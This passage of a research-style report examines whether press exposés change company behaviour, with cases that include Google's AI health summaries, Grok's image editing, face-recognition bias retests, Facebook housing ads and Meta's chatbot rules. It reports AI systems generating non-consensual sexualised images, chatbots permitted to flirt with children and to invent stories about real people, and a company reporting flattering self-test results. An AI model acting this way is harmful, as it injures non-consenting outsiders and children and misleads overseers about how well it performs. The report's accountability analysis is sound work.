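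Many AI harms fall on people who are not the company's customers. A chatbot user who gets dangerous medical advice can switch to a competitor, as can anyone who reads about it, but the defendants whom COMPAS scored could not, because the customer was a public agency. People who get robocalls are not the caller's customers either, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it. If the British pattern holds for AI companies, exposing harms to outsiders will cost the company little unless its customers care about strangers or officials step in.

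When a company doesn't sell to the public, reporters can sometimes still put pressure on it by naming another company in the supply chain that does. Shoppers had no dealings with the supplier of Kohler's cameras, but they did buy from Kohler, which acted within days.

Nobody seems to have tested the pattern properly on AI companies. The closest work, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), matches 1,901 AI incidents to the risks companies disclose in their securities filings. The filings covered half of the matched incidents, and covered failures of the system itself far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. That would fit with harm to outsiders costing companies little, but a filing reflects what a company thinks investors need to know, and the harm may eventually cost more than the filing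 suggests. Researchers have yet to link the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a larger drop, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21% after an AI incident. It covers only five American firms. A single company that lost 90% of its value would account for 18 of those 21 points, so the average is no guide to what a typical AI scandal costs.

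In a VoxEU column, the British study's three researchers concluded that regulators should fine companies much more heavily for harming outsiders than for harming customers. The press adds almost nothing to the expected cost of harming outsiders, so meeting the deterrence condition depends almost entirely on the fine.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The studies discussed so far concern companies named in the publicity, or firms connected with them. Publicity would achieve much more if it also changed the behaviour of companies that only read about others' exposure. The best evidence that it can comes from American workplace safety.

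In May 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told all its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff is $40,000, a workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first should get a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff publicly, so companies had no reason to try to keep their penalties just below it. Johnson then examined the results of later inspections at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

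A press release led to 73% fewer violations at such workplaces within five kilometres, or about 1.7 fewer per inspection, according to Johnson's 2017 working paper. These workplaces also had fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents, which suggests that employers had made the work safer and not just tidied up their records. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away.

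The 73% figure estimates the effect of an actual press release, which crossing the cutoff made more likely but did not guarantee. The study's online appendix also gives a simpler comparison, between neighbours of workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. It shows a difference of 0.43 violations, against an average of 2.29. Broken down by period, the difference was 0.42 in the first six months, 0.70 in the next six, 0.37 in the second year and 0.50 in the third. Each of these four figures has a margin of error of about half a violation, so only the second is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign of the effect fading.

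Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The earlier working paper gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions, as the fivefold change between versions shows, so the measured effect on neighbours is the better number to remember.

Johnson's most useful finding for other industries is that workplaces in areas with strong unions improved substantially after a press release about a neighbour, even if they had no union themselves. Workplaces in areas with weak unions did not improve. If managers had simply become more afraid of inspectors, workplaces in both kinds of area should have improved. Employers seem to have acted because their workers could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

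Business customers can apply the same pressure. A week after OSHA publicised violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from it. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

This fits the British evidence well. In an unsafe factory, the people at risk are workers the employer needs, and they can refuse to cooperate. Staff at AI companies may have similar power, especially engineers with offers from competitors, but a faulty product rarely harms them, so they would have to act on behalf of others. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) quotes Johnson on workers at Google and Starbucks who publicise their employers' bad practices on social media, though he offers this as a subject for future research.

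Other features of the OSHA case are hard to reproduce. An inspector had already established the facts and set a penalty before reporters heard about it, so employers had little reason to doubt the story. They knew that the same inspectors could visit them next. A journalist who tests a chatbot has neither advantage, although the gala comes closer because ministries help produce it. Johnson could measure the effect because OSHA inspects thousands of similar workplaces every year. No one keeps a comparable record of violations by AI companies, so even a large deterrent effect among them could go unnoticed.

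There is only crude evidence of how the gala affects companies it does not name. RADII's *Why Consumer Rights Day has Companies Quaking in China* quotes a newspaper figure that consumer complaints in China rose 44% in 2017. That rise seems inconsistent with a strong deterrent effect, but complaints also increase when people shop more or find it easier to complain.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

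Newspaper closures offer another way to test whether the press restrains companies. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines 33 closures of American daily newspapers, using federal records of 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities belonging to listed companies, from factories and refineries to shops. In the three years after a closure, violations at facilities in the affected counties rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to facilities elsewhere.

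A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt managers to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The increase in violations came mainly from large firms and firms that local papers had covered heavily, although a recession would presumably affect less visible firms in the same county too. It also came mainly from counties where the closed newspaper had been the only one. Violations rose even after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but had no obvious effect on how companies ran their plants.

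The records include only violations that an agency detected. If reporters had been helping the agencies find violations, some would have gone undetected after the newspaper closed, and the true increase would be larger than the recorded one.

The 15.2% is less certain than it looks, though the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Because most facilities have no penalty in a given year, Heese and colleagues added one dollar to each penalty and measured the result on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, going from nothing to $15,000 counts for about 14 times as much as going from $15,000 to $30,000, so the percentage depends heavily on a few facilities that went from no penalty to some penalty. They estimate that the average closure added about $1.2 million in penalties over three years across about 41 facilities.

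Even so, this is closer to the situation of an unnamed company than a share price study is. Most of these facilities had probably never been investigated by journalists, and their managers behaved somewhat worse once nobody local might investigate them. The effect on the number of violations is small compared with Johnson's, as one would expect, since a newspaper that might report something is a weaker threat than a press release about a nearby factory.

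OpenAI and Google would hardly notice the loss of one newsroom, because many others cover them. The result applies better to companies that sell software to a single county's police, courts or schools. The local daily may be the only outlet interested in such a contract.

### Which companies reporters choose

A newspaper pays the full cost of an investigation but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a story costs $30,000 to report, has a 40% chance of producing enough proof to print, and would bring the newspaper $50,000 in subscriptions and prestige if printed. The expected return is $20,000, which is less than the cost, so a newspaper that watches its budget will drop the idea, even if the story would have saved the public millions. Donors and prizes make up some of the difference.

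Big investigations can also keep outlets from reporting other stories. Daily Maverick's *Measuring journalism's impact* describes a survey of 55 outlets that took part in the Pandora Papers, an international investigation based on leaked documents. Sixteen said the project had left them unable to report other stories, including ones about deforestation, local corruption and human trafficking. Five said their journalists had faced legal intimidation or threats of violence.

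Advertising can also influence the choice. Local newspapers get about 60% of their revenue from it, and Heese and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these papers slant their coverage in favour of local companies. Readers may also dislike attacks on the town's largest employer. A news organisation that depends on an AI company for licensing fees or web traffic would have the same conflict of interest. The closure study suggests that these pressures do not silence the local press altogether, since companies behaved worse without it.

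Stories about famous consumer products take less work to report and interest more readers. Thomas Germain needed only 20 minutes and a personal website to fool the best-known chatbots, which millions of readers had used. ProPublica spent two years on COMPAS, which most people had never heard of. Software that screens job applicants or insurance claims is more like COMPAS. Reporters cannot open an account and try it, readers would not recognise its name in a headline, and the people it wrongs are not its customers. Companies that sell such software are less likely to attract an investigation, and they would lose less business if one were published.

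## What exposed AI companies change, and for how long

Companies usually change something after reporters investigate them, but it is much rarer for anyone to repeat the test to see whether the change worked. The existing retests probably overstate how often changes fail, because a newsroom tends to go back when it suspects that a promise was empty. Academics have less reason to choose cases that way, and their retests have produced more encouraging results.

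### Google and the liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people misleading medical advice. For example, when users asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, the feature gave numbers without explaining that the range depends on a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, medicines and existing illnesses, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. A person with serious liver disease could check a lab report against those numbers and conclude that nothing was wrong.

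Google then removed the summaries for two exact searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Neither search produced a summary when a journalist tried them that week for Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But the Guardian found that slightly rewording the questions could still produce one, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports.

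Blocking two phrases was a cosmetic change, since patients rarely type a question in the exact words that a newspaper printed. But a liver test has no single normal range, and showing no summary is better than showing a misleading one, so blocking the phrases immediately is a sensible first step while engineers work on the general fault. A retest within days can show only that they have not fixed that fault yet.

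A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not comment on individual removals and concentrates on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* reports that Google also defended the feature's overall reliability, citing its use of reputable sources and the in-house clinicians who assess disputed cases. Even if all of that is true, the liver answers could still be dangerous, because a system that is right about most illnesses can be badly wrong about one. To judge overall reliability, outsiders would need to know how many summaries the clinicians had reviewed and how many they had rejected.

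The Guardian then looked at how Google presents its health answers. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company was playing down warnings that the advice might be wrong, a problem that blocking a few phrases would not fix. Google had said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice.

### Grok's public account and its private chatbot

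Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it privately, or publicly through an account on Musk's social network X. In summer 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and by January 2026 people were using it to undress women in photographs, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Some reports said it could also produce sexualised images of minors, and regulators in many countries began asking questions.

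On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the measures applied to all users, including paying ones. About a week later the European non-profit AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals.

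Nine reporters then ran a more systematic check for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked Grok to alter pictures of people and often told it that those people did not consent. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to Malwarebytes (2026). In a second round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.

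The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but if nothing had changed between the rounds, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The Independent noted that Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes to policy or randomness. The prompts were also hand-picked, so they don't show how often ordinary users got such images.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This comparison is more informative than the one between the two rounds because it shows that other companies had already built chatbots that decline these requests, so xAI could not plausibly blame the state of the technology.

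Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in such large numbers, while the chatbot still made them when asked. But the news site MediaNama found that the account still undressed women in photographs that users submitted. The wording of X's announcement promised only to restrain the account, though many readers must have understood it to cover all of Grok.

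A company reacting to publicity has the most reason to fix what the public can see. Anyone, including reporters and regulators, can see the account's posts, but an image made in a private chat becomes public only if somebody shares it. The people in the images were often not the users who requested them, so the harm fell on outsiders, and harm of that kind cost British financial firms the least. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

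### Face recognition six months later

An older case allows a comparison between companies that an exposé named and companies it did not. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Their photographs, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, were far more balanced by sex and skin colour than the collections most developers used. All three products did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. For men with lighter skin, Microsoft's product made no errors and IBM's had an error rate of 0.3%.

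The researchers sent their paper to the companies on 19 December 2017, and the New York Times covered the findings on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
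|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | About 34% | About 4% |
| IBM | Yes | 35% | 17% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 21% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies had probably not just trained their software on the test pictures, because the researchers had not released the collection to anyone. But the published paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection, and IBM made its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on that version, about a fifth of the rate the outside retest found. IBM had counted only the answers about which its software was at least 99% confident, and a company testing its own fix can use such choices to get a flattering result without making up any numbers.

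The publicity's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because face recognition was getting better everywhere in those years. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible, and the two may have improved as quickly as the named companies from a worse start. The table does show that in August 2018 they performed about as well as the named companies had fifteen months earlier.

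The large gains for darker-skinned women are weak evidence of a targeted response. If general progress had cut every group's errors by the same proportion, the group with the most errors would still have gained the most percentage points. At IBM, errors on darker-skinned women fell by about half, while errors on the whole set of photographs fell by nearly two-thirds.

The timing of the updates is better evidence. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December warning, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after 189 and 190 days. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when announcing their updates. IBM's release came only two weeks after the Times article, which left very little time to retrain and ship a product, so IBM had probably started when it received the paper in December. The private warning may deserve as much credit as the article, though the companies knew that publication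 would follow.

Amazon provides a second before-and-after comparison. The 2019 paper named the company, whose accuracy in guessing sex from the parliamentary photographs differed by 31 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests from October 2019 of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, a company no public audit had covered. The tests used 20 new pictures of each of 80 celebrities. The gap was 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai. The two sets of pictures are not directly comparable, but Clarifai's result shows that the celebrity photographs were not easy for every system.

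Ordinary progress alone seems an unlikely explanation, because it would require each named company to have improved by coincidence around the time researchers named it, while the unnamed one, Clarifai, did not. But Clarifai is also much smaller and has less money for repairs. Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, though the pattern appeared twice. Microsoft was tested on new faces 20 months after the Times article, so its repair meets both conditions for a durable change.

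Microsoft fixed the publicized fault, which was that its software mistook darker-skinned women for men, but the software still worked worse on darker-skinned women when estimating age. Raji and colleagues also tested whether the products could estimate each celebrity's age to within eight years. Microsoft's and Amazon's accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for the group they served best. Clarifai's gap was 11 points. No public audit had covered age, and Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have tested them.

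IBM's attempt at a remedy also created a new problem of consent. It assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs to make its training data more varied. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs being used in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during the protests over racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. These decisions did more to protect people from harm than better benchmark scores could, but they followed the protests as well as the research.

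### Facebook's housing advertisements

In October 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters that excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the order within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits publishing a housing advertisement that indicates a preference based on race. Facebook replied that its policies already banned discrimination and that "Ethnic Affinity" was not race, because it inferred the label from the pages and posts people liked. When the reporters asked why it listed the label under "Demographics", the company said it planned to move it.

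The federal housing department began to examine Facebook's practices, and the company promised software to detect discriminatory advertisements. In February 2017, Facebook announced that the software was ready. The Washington Post ran the headline "Facebook cracks down on ads that discriminate", so the company got credit for the software nine months before reporters checked whether it worked.

ProPublica tested Facebook's advertising system again that November, partly because Facebook's top lawyer had just told the Senate about extra layers of review. It submitted an advertisement for a fictional flat with the same targeting as the year before, and Facebook approved it within minutes. The reporters could find only a cosmetic change in the ordering system. Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" to "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors".

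The reporters also bought dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as Jews, mothers of high school pupils, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. They bought another that ran only in the majority-white ZIP codes of Brooklyn. Facebook approved them all, each within three minutes except the one that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22 minutes.

Facebook blamed "a technical failure" and said its system had successfully flagged millions of other advertisements, a figure that doesn't show how many it missed. By then the housing department had closed its inquiry, so the company was under less pressure than in the weeks after the first story.

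In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued Facebook, alleging that landlords could still hide advertisements from mothers, disabled people and Spanish speakers (ProPublica, 2018). Facebook settled a year later and agreed to stop letting housing advertisers target people by age, sex or ZIP code.

That settlement dealt with the choices advertisers could make. Facebook's own software also decides which people in the chosen audience see an advertisement, and neither advertisers nor users can inspect that process, as NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023) explains. A landlord who did not want to discriminate could choose an audience that was half black and still reach mostly white people. ProPublica's test could not have detected this, because the reporters deleted each advertisement as soon as Facebook approved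 it.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, over its delivery software as well as its targeting tools. A court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta gave up a tool for finding audiences and built the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to narrow the demographic difference between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the advertisement. For example, if women make up 50% of the people targeted and 35% of those who see the advertisement, the gap to reduce is 15 points.

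Meta introduced the system in January 2023, more than six years after the first story. Reporters had exposed the fault and Meta had responded to the publicity with several promises, but it took one settlement to get the targeting menu changed and another to get the delivery software changed. The second settlement included agreed targets and regular reviews under court supervision until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. If the supervision ended on schedule, maintaining the system is now up to Meta, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it got worse.

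The New York Times had been in a similar position, and its lasting change also began with a court case. It lost a lawsuit under the same Act in 1989 and agreed to check its housing advertisements. It was still doing so in 2016, with software that caught phrases like "whites only" and staff who looked into possible code words such as "near churches".

### YouTube's conspiracy videos

YouTube's case is unusual because researchers measured its conduct every day before and after it promised to change. Newspapers, academics and legislators had criticised the site for steering viewers towards conspiracy theories. On 25 January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

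Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) had started collecting data for *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* the previous October. Each day they took the newest video from more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. Over 15 months they collected more than 8 million recommendations. They trained a program to estimate how likely a video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. When they checked the results by hand, they found that 78% of the flagged videos did promote one, and they corrected their totals for the errors.

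The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019, briefly reaching 3% in early June. That month, YouTube claimed it had halved the time people spent watching such videos through its recommendations, and in December it put the reduction at 70%. Faddoul and colleagues found both claims mostly consistent with their own data.

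The results were worse when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. By that measure, conspiracy videos were least common in May 2019 and then increased again. By February 2020 they were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced its measures. Even that figure may slightly overstate the measures' effect, because the announcement came just after a boom in conspiracy videos, and booms fade by themselves.

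YouTube certainly caused some of the fall, however. Ten channels that had accounted for more than a fifth of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 dropped to less than 0.5%, and waning public interest would not have affected those channels so selectively. But five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to a quarter. Most of the rising channels mixed conspiracy theories with legitimate videos and seemed to benefit from being trusted. Similarly, new firms in China's robocall trade replaced those that had been exposed.

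YouTube's three examples had almost vanished from the recommendations. But YouTube still recommended videos about secret ancient technology, religious prophecies of the end of the world, and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a hidden cabal in the US government. In early 2020 the researchers found no recommended conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although there were plenty on the site. They concluded that YouTube could suppress a topic when it chose to, so the conspiracy videos it still recommended reflected its policy rather than technical limits.

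They suggest that the rebound may have happened because video makers learned to get round the filters, YouTube replaced human moderators with software, or YouTube relaxed its criteria because people were watching less. Data from outside the company can't distinguish between these explanations. The study covered only the recommendations that YouTube shows to a viewer it knows nothing about, and people with a history of watching conspiracy videos were probably recommended many more of them.

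### Bad news and new rules at three platforms

A handful of retests can't show whether bad press usually leads to change. Katzenbach, Nahema Marchal and other researchers tried to measure this in a study introduced in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting* (Katzenbach, 2024). They collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 American and British outlets published between 2005 and 2021. A language model classified about a third of the articles as negative. The researchers compared the coverage with 252 substantive changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines.

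Their method comes from medicine, where survival analysis estimates how treatments and other factors affect the time until a patient dies or falls ill. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those who have not had it yet. A patient dies only once, but Facebook changed its policies 126 times in the data, so the researchers used a version for recurrent events. After each policy change the clock goes back to zero, and so does the pile of negative articles. The model is roughly

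$$h_k(t) = h_{0k}(t)\, e^{\beta N(t) + \gamma Z(t)},$$

where $t$ is the time since the last policy change, $h_k(t)$ is the hazard of the $k$-th change, $h_{0k}(t)$ is its baseline level, $N(t)$ is the negative coverage that has piled up since the last change, and $Z(t)$ stands for the other factors the researchers controlled for. The number to look at is $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that negative coverage makes no difference.

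The estimate was 1.06, so each additional unit of negative coverage went with a 6% higher rate of policy change. The effect compounds, so ten units would raise the rate by 79% ($1.06^{10} \approx 1.79$). The 6% is an average over time. The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous policy change and lasted about 32 weeks. It did not depend on how profitable the company was, and articles that criticised a platform's policies had no more effect than other bad news.

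News about regulatory action was associated with a lower rate of policy change (a ratio of 0.87), as was a recent change by a competitor (0.68), which is surprising because both might be expected to push a company into acting. Perhaps companies wait to see what a regulator will demand before they rewrite anything, but the study was not designed to test that. It also cannot prove that the articles caused the changes. A scandal such as Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy's misuse of Facebook users' data, leads to negative coverage but also worries company lawyers, who might have revised the policy even without the coverage. The researchers checked for the reverse effect and found no sign that policy changes led to more negative coverage.

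The study also counted edits to documents without examining what the edits said, which matters more for judging exposés. A stricter rule, a looser one and a new paragraph about cookies would each count as one change. Even a strict rule may have little effect on what the company's software does. Facebook's policies banned discriminatory advertisements in both 2016 and 2017, but the company approved one within 15 minutes in 2016 and dozens in 2017.

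The count can also miss changes in conduct. For YouTube, the researchers tracked only the terms of service and the privacy policy, so they would have missed a change to its recommendation software unless the company had also edited one of those documents. The study is good evidence that these companies pay attention to the press, but only a retest can show how they act in response.

### The cases compared

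In the table, a variant is a new example of the same fault, and the interval runs from the exposé or the company's promise to the retest.

| Case | Interval | Published example fixed? | Variants fixed? | Still fixed after a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's liver test summaries | Days | Yes | No | Less than a year has passed |
| Grok's image editing | Under three weeks | Largely on the public account, not in the chatbot | No | Less than a year has passed |
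| Face++, guessing sex | 6 months | Mostly | Not tested | Not tested |
| IBM, guessing sex | 6 months | Errors halved | Not tested | Not tested; IBM left the market in 2020 |
| Microsoft, guessing sex | 6 and 20 months | Yes | Yes for new faces, but a large gap in estimating age | Yes |
| Amazon, guessing sex | Under 10 months | Not retested on the same photographs | Yes for new faces, but a large gap in estimating age | Not tested |
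| Facebook's housing advertisements | 13 months | No | No | No; legal settlements later changed the system |
| YouTube's conspiracy recommendations | 13 months | Yes, for the topics YouTube had named | Partly | Partly; 40% below the starting level |

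## How exposés set regulators, lawmakers and courts in motion

Facebook rebuilt its housing advertising system because of two legal settlements, and Chinese inspectors raid companies within hours of the 315 gala. In both cases, the exposé had much of its effect because it led people with legal powers to use them.

Getting from a story to an enforceable order takes four steps. First, reporters need evidence that officials lack or have been ignoring. Second, somebody with a public platform, often a legislator, has to demand action. Third, an agency or court with authority over the company has to take up the demand. Fourth, the outcome has to bind the company, as a judgment, settlement or statute does. Demands are easy to make, since a senator can write a letter the morning after a story appears. Binding orders are much rarer, and a company beyond the authorities' reach can ignore them.

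### Meta's rulebook for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its AI assistant and for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document was more than 200 pages long, according to Global News' reprint of the story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let the assistant write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer.

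Reuters had sent Meta questions earlier that month, and before the story ran, Meta deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. But it did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the deleted examples had contradicted the company's real policies, which it had enforced inconsistently. If that is right, deleting them may have changed little about how the chatbots behave, and outsiders would have to test the chatbots from teenagers' accounts to find out.

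The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. A company can explain a bad transcript as a malfunction, but an approved rulebook shows that staff considered the conduct and allowed it. Lawyers who have to prove what a company knew will find that much more useful than another transcript.

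### Letters, then orders

The next day, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Meta asking for every draft and final version of the rules and a list of the products they governed, and said he intended to find out who had approved the rules (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). In another letter, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) criticized Meta's response because nobody outside the company knew what the revisions entailed or whether they covered violent and false content.

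In 2023, Senator Edward Markey asked Meta to keep minors off its chatbots. In a new letter, published by his office, he complained that the company had disregarded him and repeated the request. The first letter relied on a prediction and the second on Meta's own document. Because the request was the same, the letters are about as close as this case comes to a controlled comparison. Meta still did not do what he asked.

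A letter from a senator has no legal force, but Hawley had somewhat more leverage because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee held a hearing that September, where parents testified about children who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Hawley then demanded documents from five companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

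State attorneys general can do more because they can sue under their states' consumer protection laws. PPC Land reported that Texas opened an investigation within four days of the story about Meta's internal rules. A week later, 44 attorneys general warned 13 companies, including Google, Anthropic and Apple, to stop harming children. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), the Tennessee Attorney General's announcement of the warning, cited Meta's internal documents, so the exposure of Meta's rules also led to warnings for other companies.

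The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, followed with an inquiry in September. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists seven recipients of its orders, though two were Meta and its subsidiary Instagram. The FTC asked what the companies had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions and to limit the harm to children. It used a power meant for studying an industry, so the recipients had to answer questions but did not have to change anything. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), so the Reuters story may have sped up an inquiry that the agency was already considering.

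Meta kept making changes during these months. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that both companies promised tighter controls on conversations with children and teenagers. In October, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to block AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, and see what topics their teenagers discussed. Three months later, Meta said it would withdraw the characters from teenagers worldwide until it had built a new version. The announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta had put children at risk of sexual exploitation (Fortune, 2026).

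| Date | What Meta did | What officials did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Deleted the rules on romance with children after questions from Reuters | | Global News |
| 15 August | | Hawley set a deadline of 19 September for the documents | Hawley |
| 15 August | | Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas | PPC Land |
| 18 August | | Texas began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | PPC Land |
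| 25 August | | 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies | Tennessee Attorney General |
| 11 September | | The FTC sent its orders | Lennett |
| 18 September | | Hawley widened his requests to five companies | Office of Senator Hawley |
| 17 October | Promised parental controls for early 2026 | | Mosseri and Wang |
| 23 January 2026 | Announced a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | | Mosseri and Wang |

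The deletion in early August is the only change that can clearly be attributed to Reuters alone. By October, senators, attorneys general, the FTC and bereaved parents were all pressing Meta for similar changes, and Mosseri and Wang's post does not mention any of them.

The January pause protected teenagers more than any other step on the list, because the paused chatbots could no longer flirt with them. Meta's general assistant stayed available to teenagers throughout. The pause is also the step with the most obvious rival explanation, which is the trial in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state had sued in 2023, so the trial would have taken place even if Reuters had never seen the rulebook.

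### New laws and old lawsuits

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists three state laws that restrict companion chatbots, in California, New York and Connecticut. California's law lets private individuals sue, so its enforcement does not depend on a regulator. The Reuters story cannot have prompted the California or New York laws, because New York enacted its law in May 2025, three months before the story was published, and California's bill had been before the legislature since that January. The story may have helped the California bill through its final votes that September.

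By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects that many of them merely copy social media measures that Ambrose considers ineffective, such as age checks and blanket bans. Whether or not Ambrose is right about age checks, a vivid story gives lawmakers one example to legislate against, and a law written around that example can miss the next version of the fault, just as a company's fix can.

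It is easy to credit the wrong story for the large sums that Meta agreed or was ordered to pay in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Later that month, a federal judge approved a settlement with 51 attorneys general. PPC Land (2026) added up the settlement's schedules to a maximum of $17.2 billion, mostly spread over ten years.

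But the states had filed that case in October 2023, nearly two years before the Reuters story, and it concerned addictive design and the collection of young children's data. The settlement's main terms limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, hide the number of likes and require better age checks. New Mexico's attorney general complained that the settlement lacked protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

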